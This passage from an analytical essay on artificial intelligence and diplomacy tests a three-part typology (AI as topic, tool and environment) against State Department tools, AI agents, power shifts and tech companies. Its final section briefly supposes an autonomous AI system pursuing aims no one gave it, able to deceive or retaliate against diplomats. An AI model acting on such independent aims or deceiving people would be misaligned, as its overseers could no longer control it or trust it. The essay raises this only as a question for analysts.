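- The total for 2026 should reach nearly two million hours, worth $94 million.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, they would save more than six million hours a year. Two million hours a year would correspond to about 19,000 people saving that much, so the average may cover only regular users. Even the lower total is a large amount of time, but it doesn't show whether the cables have improved or whether anyone at headquarters has more time to read them.

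The department has also moved away from separate products. Its playbook for other agencies, published in July 2026, recommends a shared platform that can hold many tools, such as StateChat, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). Höne's 2019 proposal for a small unit free to experiment seems modest by comparison, though the platform also includes protected spaces where staff can test their own ideas.

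Other ministries offer examples but few numbers. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi in 2024, a synthetic spokesperson who delivers official statements on consular matters so that human press officers can focus on media strategy and disinformation. David Lammy argued for AI when he was Britain's foreign secretary, saying that diplomacy needs "machine speed" but will always have a human touch at its heart, as RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, reported. At the UN, the political department's Innovation Cell has tried out tools that support negotiators, Höne told CEBRI-Journal. UNICEF uses an AI platform to assess people's needs and direct its resources, Sevin and Eken write.

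Most of these uses involve text or routine requests. Ministries have been more cautious about using AI in negotiation itself, though Slunkin describes how a team could use it to prepare. A model given the other side's speeches, past positions and negotiating style plays the opponent, and diplomats test their proposals on it to find possible compromises and weak arguments. He imagines later versions that simulate thousands of such talks and estimate that a certain offer raises the chance of a deal by 34%. Such a precise figure would deserve suspicion, since the model learns mainly from what governments have said and done before, and negotiations often succeed because a government does something new.

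### AI agents

Unlike a chatbot, which responds to questions, an AI agent can pursue a goal over many steps without a prompt each time. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who works on AI governance, describes what this could mean for a delegation in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*. One agent could follow six committees at once and have a briefing ready at seven every morning. Another could check a draft position paper, find that it contradicts a statement from two months earlier and suggest new wording. A third could prepare an analysis that the capital has just requested while a diplomat is still in a meeting.

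Pérez-Hernández, who has built simulated embassies, thinks three diplomats with well-configured AI agents could do work that used to require fifteen. No delegation has yet tested this estimate at work. The argument that agents could preserve institutional memory is easier to accept. Diplomats usually change posts every three or four years, and an agent with access to the files could tell a newcomer what the country's position was on the last draft.

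Pérez-Hernández reserves the phrase "passive tool" for the chatbot, but an agent is still a tool in Höne's sense as long as it does diplomats' work on their behalf. Her category depends on what the AI is for and doesn't require a person to start each step, just as a human assistant can prepare a briefing unasked and still be working for the ambassador.

The scale of assisted, augmented and automated intelligence fits agents less well. It measures how much of a task the AI performs, on the assumption that someone has already chosen the task. An agent that monitors six committees also selects what to bring to the diplomat's attention. A diplomat who writes every word of a statement appears to have received only assistance, but may never have learned about an amendment that the agent filtered out as unimportant. A ministry would need to record separately whether the diplomat or the agent decides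 what to work on.

The State Department is trying to keep those decisions with its staff. In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, said employees would be responsible for their AI agents' actions and the outcomes, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). Agents could help stress-test a foreign policy but would not decide one. Her main example of a task for agents was relocating thousands of diplomats every two or three years, which includes arrangements for their children, schools and pets and involves dozens of computer systems.

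By October the department had $17.3 million for the work. Will (2026) reports in *New TMF investments* that agents will handle help-desk processes and assist with research and scenario planning, and that employees will be able to build their own agents. The fund expects to save more than 100,000 hours a year and promises that a person will review "every automated decision".

That promise partly conflicts with the savings, because careful review takes time. Quick review risks what a speaker at the MOVE 37 session called "sleeping at the wheel", according to Digital Watch. A relocation form is fairly simple to check against the rules, but research is harder to check because the reviewer would have to know what the agent left out.

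### Whether the category puts technology first

Sevin and Eken object to asking what AI can do for diplomacy. They think the question leads ministries and scholars to concentrate on the parts of diplomacy that suit computers, such as data and drafting, and to neglect trust, empathy and personal contact. As a cautionary example, they cite the virtual embassies that Sweden, and then a few other countries, opened in the online world Second Life. All had closed by the time they wrote. They recommend that diplomats first identify their problems and then see whether AI helps.

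The 2019 report partly anticipates this objection. It stresses that AI is not an end in itself, and it starts from the functions of diplomacy, which existed long before computers. But it then asks which tasks AI can take on, and the objection applies to that step. A ministry that searches the table of functions for uses of AI will find many in reporting and very few in building trust, and will probably spend accordingly.

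This matters most in mediation, the subject of Höne's November 2019 report, since a mediator can achieve little without the parties' trust. Sevin and Eken point to research on AI in the game of Diplomacy, where an algorithm rates players as trustworthy if they have kept their promises so far. Trust between states also depends on history, culture and personal relationships. They give the example of the water negotiations between Jordan and Israel in the 1990s, in which building trust helped the two countries move from conflict to cooperation. AI could have supplied hydrological data for such talks, but the parties would still have had to trust each other.

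They also warn that states rely on commercial AI platforms whose owners have interests of their own. The State Department relies on such platforms. According to Reuters, StateChat uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft. The tools that individual diplomats have adopted come largely from Google. Some of their technical criticism is now out of date. They cite error rates from 2023, when chatbots were found to invent between 3% and 27% of their content, and models have improved greatly since.

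Höne calls AI a tool, but she agrees with some of this. In the CEBRI-Journal interview, she supported her point about the responsibility of AI's makers by quoting the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". She also recalled that foreign ministries had rushed onto social media because they felt left behind, and had asked about the algorithms only after the damage became visible. Sevin and Eken draw a similar lesson from Second Life. However, Höne would keep the tool category and have diplomats question each tool before adopting it, while Sevin and Eken would not begin with tools.

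Knowing how ministries use the time they save would help settle the disagreement. TMF states that State Department teams now spend more time on analysis and building relationships, which is what Sevin and Eken want from diplomats. It gives figures for the hours saved but not for the hours spent with foreign counterparts.

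## AI as a change in the setting of diplomacy, and how the three categories overlap

AI can weaken a foreign ministry's position even if the ministry never negotiates about AI or uses it. A rival may grow richer through AI, or a foreign company may control computing power that the country depends on. The category of AI as a changing environment covers such effects.

The 2019 report's case for the category has four steps:

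1. Each epoch has a defining technology.
2. Control of that technology confers power.
3. AI may be the defining technology of the present epoch.
4. AI may therefore shift the balance of power between states.

Bjola repeated the last two steps in his Real Instituto Elcano paper, where he wrote that AI could "reshape the foundation of the international order".

The second step has some historical support. Kurbalija describes how Britain linked its empire by the "All Red Line", a telegraph network that did not rely on foreign powers, and gained great strategic influence from its near-monopoly on international communication. But other countries could not easily lay their own cables, and AI may be easier to copy. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when many countries built up the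 same industries. Companies lead AI development, and military algorithms may closely resemble civilian ones, so early leaders could struggle to keep their advantage. AI would then still change the balance of power, but by narrowing the gap between strong and weak states.

Sevin and Eken are sceptical of the whole line of reasoning. They write that academics and pundits have predicted groundbreaking change with each new technology, and that it has hardly ever come. That is a good reason to distrust forecasters, but AI could still be an exception.

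### What else changes besides the balance of power

Höne's usual example, the AI arms race between the United States and China, concerns only the two strongest states. She told CEBRI-Journal that AI might also widen the digital divide, the gap between those with the resources to benefit from digital technology and those without. Countries that cannot develop or deploy AI would fall further behind in their economies and foreign policy. She wanted international organisations to do much of the work of closing the gap, and suggested this as a possible task for an international AI agency.

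Technology companies have grown more powerful too. Höne dates the "tech-lash", the public's realisation of how much power these companies had, to the mid-2010s. Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and more than two dozen countries have since appointed tech diplomats, according to Bjola and Kornprobst's *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (2025).

In her November 2019 report on peace mediation, Höne added two changes that matter to mediators. The first is misinformation. For example, a forged recording of a delegation leader could wreck a ceasefire before anyone had shown it to be fake. The second is conflict that is partly about AI itself. A mediator in such a dispute would face AI as both a topic and a changing environment.

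### Doubts at the launch, and the evidence since

The panel on geostrategy at the report's launch was less sure that AI would upset the international order. Höne and Chivot report that Maaike Verbruggen, a security researcher, warned that talk of an AI arms race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If each government speeds up because it believes the other is racing, they end up in a race. She said that because military capabilities are a strong symbol of power, competition was driving development faster than anyone could think through its security dilemmas. She added that one country's gain from AI need not be another's loss, especially in the economy. She saw clear obstacles to further military use and expected no major shift in the balance of power.

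Verbruggen's two points are compatible, because a race can be costly and dangerous even if neither side gains an advantage. In that case AI would have changed the environment of diplomacy without changing the balance of power, an outcome that the report's four-step argument leaves out.

Richard Stirling, who runs the consultancy Oxford Insights, called AI a power amplifier. He thought it might make countries more equal, but saw a risk that it would entrench the imbalance between those that produce AI and those that consume it.

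Stirling's consultancy publishes an index of how ready governments are to use AI. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) combined the index's 2023 edition with four other measures. The United States scored 84.8 out of 100, Singapore 82.0, the Netherlands about 74.5 and Syria about 18. High scorers were spread over North America, Europe and Asia. China scored only about 70, largely because the index penalises weak open government, so the ranking is a poor guide to who can build powerful AI.

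Production is much more concentrated. A few firms and countries control advanced chips and the largest cloud data centres, and many governments that score well rent what they need. This fits Stirling's worry better than the comparison with steel, because many states can use AI but depend on suppliers that could cut them off.

There is little direct evidence that AI capacity brings diplomatic influence. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues tested whether countries that became readier for AI between 2019 and 2023 then improved on measures such as online public services. The effects of greater readiness and of adopting a first national AI strategy were both small and statistically uncertain, so they call readiness a "latent capacity". The test can't establish whether AI capacity brings diplomatic influence, because good online services are a weak proxy for influence over other states, and the data end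 before most foreign ministries had introduced generative AI.

### Three cases that cross the boundaries

The typology is easiest to apply by asking three questions about a case. Do states discuss, negotiate or regulate it together? Do diplomats use it in their own work? Does it change the conditions in which they work? A case can fit more than one category.

#### Lethal autonomous weapons systems

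Autonomous weapons are a topic of diplomacy, because states discuss them at the Geneva talks, and they also change its environment, because they affect what states can threaten and resist. They are not a tool of diplomacy, since diplomats don't use them. Michael Street of NATO's communications agency expected AI to speed up military decisions, which would leave less time for diplomacy in a crisis.

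The two positive answers are connected, because military powers have resisted a ban. Pajares Sangay cites research on how US and Chinese political discourse treats these weapons as strategic assets, and links it to proposals to move the talks out of their blocked UN forum. The typology helps analysts notice both sides of the case, but they have to work out how one affects the other.

#### A technology company

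A large AI company fits all three categories. Governments negotiate rules for its products, diplomats use its software, and its wealth and expertise give it power over governments. Bjola and Kornprobst write that technology companies are, because of their expertise, "more powerful than most states". This claim is most convincing where a company knows things that a government cannot find out for itself, though the company still has to obey export controls and court orders.

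The roles can conflict. The State Department's chatbot relies on commercial suppliers, so American diplomats may use a supplier's system to draft a position on rules for such companies. A ministry with separate teams for AI policy, software procurement and geopolitical analysis could easily overlook this conflict, because each team would see only part of the relationship.

Diplomats also talk to companies, which is why Denmark sent them an ambassador, but none of the three questions covers this. Bjola and Kornprobst instead propose a triangle of technology, agency and order. Under agency, they ask who the actors are, whether they understand each other and how they deal with one another. A software developer, a chief executive and a diplomat may mean different things by the same words. The triangle is therefore better suited to studying a negotiation with a company than the three-part typology,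 which sorts the relations between AI and diplomacy, because companies also have relations with diplomats that don't involve their AI.

#### A negotiation tool that only large states can afford

If only large states could afford a system like the Cognitive Trade Advisor, it would be a tool for their delegations and part of a changing environment for other delegations, which would face opponents who had read every earlier agreement. Bjola expected such a system to give negotiators a competitive advantage. In his subtitle, Slunkin urges the State Department to lead "To Keep America's Global Edge", treating diplomats' tools as a source of national power.

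If the price falls, the same software may have the opposite effect. Andrew-Tony Camilleri, Malta's technical attaché to the European Union, argued at the 2019 launch that AI could act as an equaliser. The Maltese foreign affairs department that examined European Commission proposals had one person, while other countries had two or three. The effect on the diplomatic environment therefore depends on who has the tool.

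This case is less realistic than it was in 2019, because general-purpose AI tools are now cheap. Small states are more likely to lack well-kept archives, secure systems and staff who can check the results. If they ask for help with these at the UN, states' unequal ability to use AI as a tool also becomes a topic of diplomacy.

### Questions, not compartments

These cases suggest a modest reading of the typology, as three questions an analyst can ask of any case. Its categories are not mutually exclusive, and it does not explain what causes what or establish which relation matters most for a ministry. Höne's remark that the categories are "very much related in practice" supports this reading, as does Kurbalija's description of context, agenda and practice as "interdependent" dimensions.

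Diplo has not always used all three categories. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence and diplomacy* (2019), an account of a Diplo event held days after the report's launch, says AI affects diplomacy in two ways, by changing its environment and by offering new tools. Leaving out AI as a topic would be a serious error if the categories had to form a complete classification, but it is harmless if they are treated as questions, since a single event need not ask them all.

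Pajares Sangay's 2024 bachelor's thesis shows what happens when someone does treat the categories as exclusive. She searched two academic databases for peer-reviewed articles in English published from 2016 to April 2024, and gave each article one colour according to its main topic. In her scheme, governance stands for AI as a topic and geopolitics for AI as a changing environment. Her text gives a total of 89 articles, but her table of topics adds up to 93:

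| Class | Table of topics | Year-by-year chart | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 37 | 36 | 40% |
| Governance | 26 | 25 | 28% |
| Tool | 17 | 16 | 18% |
| Cross-cutting | 13 | 12 | 14% |
| Total | 93 | 89 | 100% |

The table has one more article in every class than the chart, which looks like a counting error but hardly affects the percentages. A bigger weakness is that the percentages rest on one student's judgement of what each article was mainly about, and another reader might have classified the articles differently.

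The cross-cutting class that Pajares Sangay added holds ethics, privacy and human rights, all of which the 2019 report places under AI as a topic. She needed a separate class for them because she had narrowed the topic category to governance, and because each article could have only one category, even an article on, say, biased consular software. The added class therefore also doesn't show that the typology is incomplete. The share of articles on geopolitics is more informative, though only as a rough guide. Scholars in her sample wrote about twice as often on the balance of power as on diplomats' own use of AI, although tools accounted for five of the eight articles from early 2024.

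### Whether the categories can be separated at all

Some researchers who study diplomats' daily routines object even to the modest reading. In *Practices of 'Posthuman Diplomacy' in the Digital Age*, a University of Vienna working paper, Bicchi (2025) argues against sharply distinguishing diplomats from "the digital tools, topics and context that accompany their daily practices" and proposes studying them all as a single bundle. "Posthuman" here means that the practices no longer depend on human agency alone.

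Her main example is how EU member states agree on joint foreign policy declarations. From 1973 they used COREU, an encrypted telex network with terminals in secure rooms, and sending one message could take a couple of hours. Email cut this to minutes, and WhatsApp and later Signal cut it to seconds. The faster channels also brought in political directors, senior officials who had no access point to COREU but could now negotiate wording directly in a group chat. Responsibility became harder to trace because many messages never reached an archive. Bicchi thinks the speed is also part of the reason the declarations carry less weight.

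WhatsApp was more than a tool, because it brought in new participants, made diplomats dependent on a private company's security, and affected the substance of what they agreed. Text messages also became a topic when the European Commission refused to release messages between its president and a pharmaceutical executive, and the dispute went to court. Bicchi's evidence, which includes 20 interviews, is mostly about messaging, not AI, but a language model that suggests wording could plausibly have a stronger effect of the same kind.

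An analyst can distinguish tool, context and topic without claiming that they exist separately. Kurbalija does so in his example of the printing press, even though he draws on theories that treat people and technologies as parts of one network. The press, as a new tool, helped to consolidate national languages and identities. That changed the political context and created new topics, such as how the emerging states should deal with one another, and those topics in turn encouraged better ciphers for diplomats. Describing this sequence requires separate words for all three. Bicchi relies on similar distinctions in her account of COREU when she traces how a faster channel brought in new actors and weakened the declarations.

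The reply works for analysis, but it is less useful to a ministry that assigns each of the three questions to a separate office. If the technology office chose a messaging app for convenience and security, nobody there would be responsible for noticing that the app had changed who negotiated. Bicchi's objection is a good reason to have the same people ask all three questions.

### An AI system that acts on its own

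In all three categories, AI is something that people negotiate about, work with or feel the effects of. An AI agent that carries out a ministry's instructions is a tool for that ministry. But if the ministry sent it to negotiate a fishing quota, the other country's diplomat would have to decide whether its offers were sincere and whether they bound anyone. The typology can cover this case if the diplomat treats the agent like a human envoy and attributes its offers to the state that sent it.

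That solution fails if the system pursues aims that no government or company gave it. States could negotiate about such a system, and it would change the environment of diplomacy, which Höne defines to include new actors. But the rest of that environment is a set of conditions to which diplomats adapt. If a system could bargain, retaliate or deceive, diplomats would need a strategy for dealing with it, much as they do for a hostile state.

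Bicchi thinks "diplobots" are no longer an impossibility but a practical question. However, her example is the bots that handle consular requests, and she thinks fully posthuman diplomacy is still to come. Bjola and Kornprobst's triangle has a corner for agency, but the actors they list there are people and organisations, such as engineers, investors, universities and companies. To add an AI system to that list, they would have to decide whether it qualifies because it acts independently of human instructions or because other parties are willing to deal with it.

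Höne places responsibility with the people who build and deploy AI. This is a reason to be careful about calling a system an actor, since its owner could then blame it for harm. But a system can act even when someone else is responsible for what it does. A dog's owner is liable if the dog bites, and visitors still need to know how the dog is likely to behave. A ministry could keep Höne's view of responsibility and add a fourth question to the typology, about whether an AI system is itself one of the parties.
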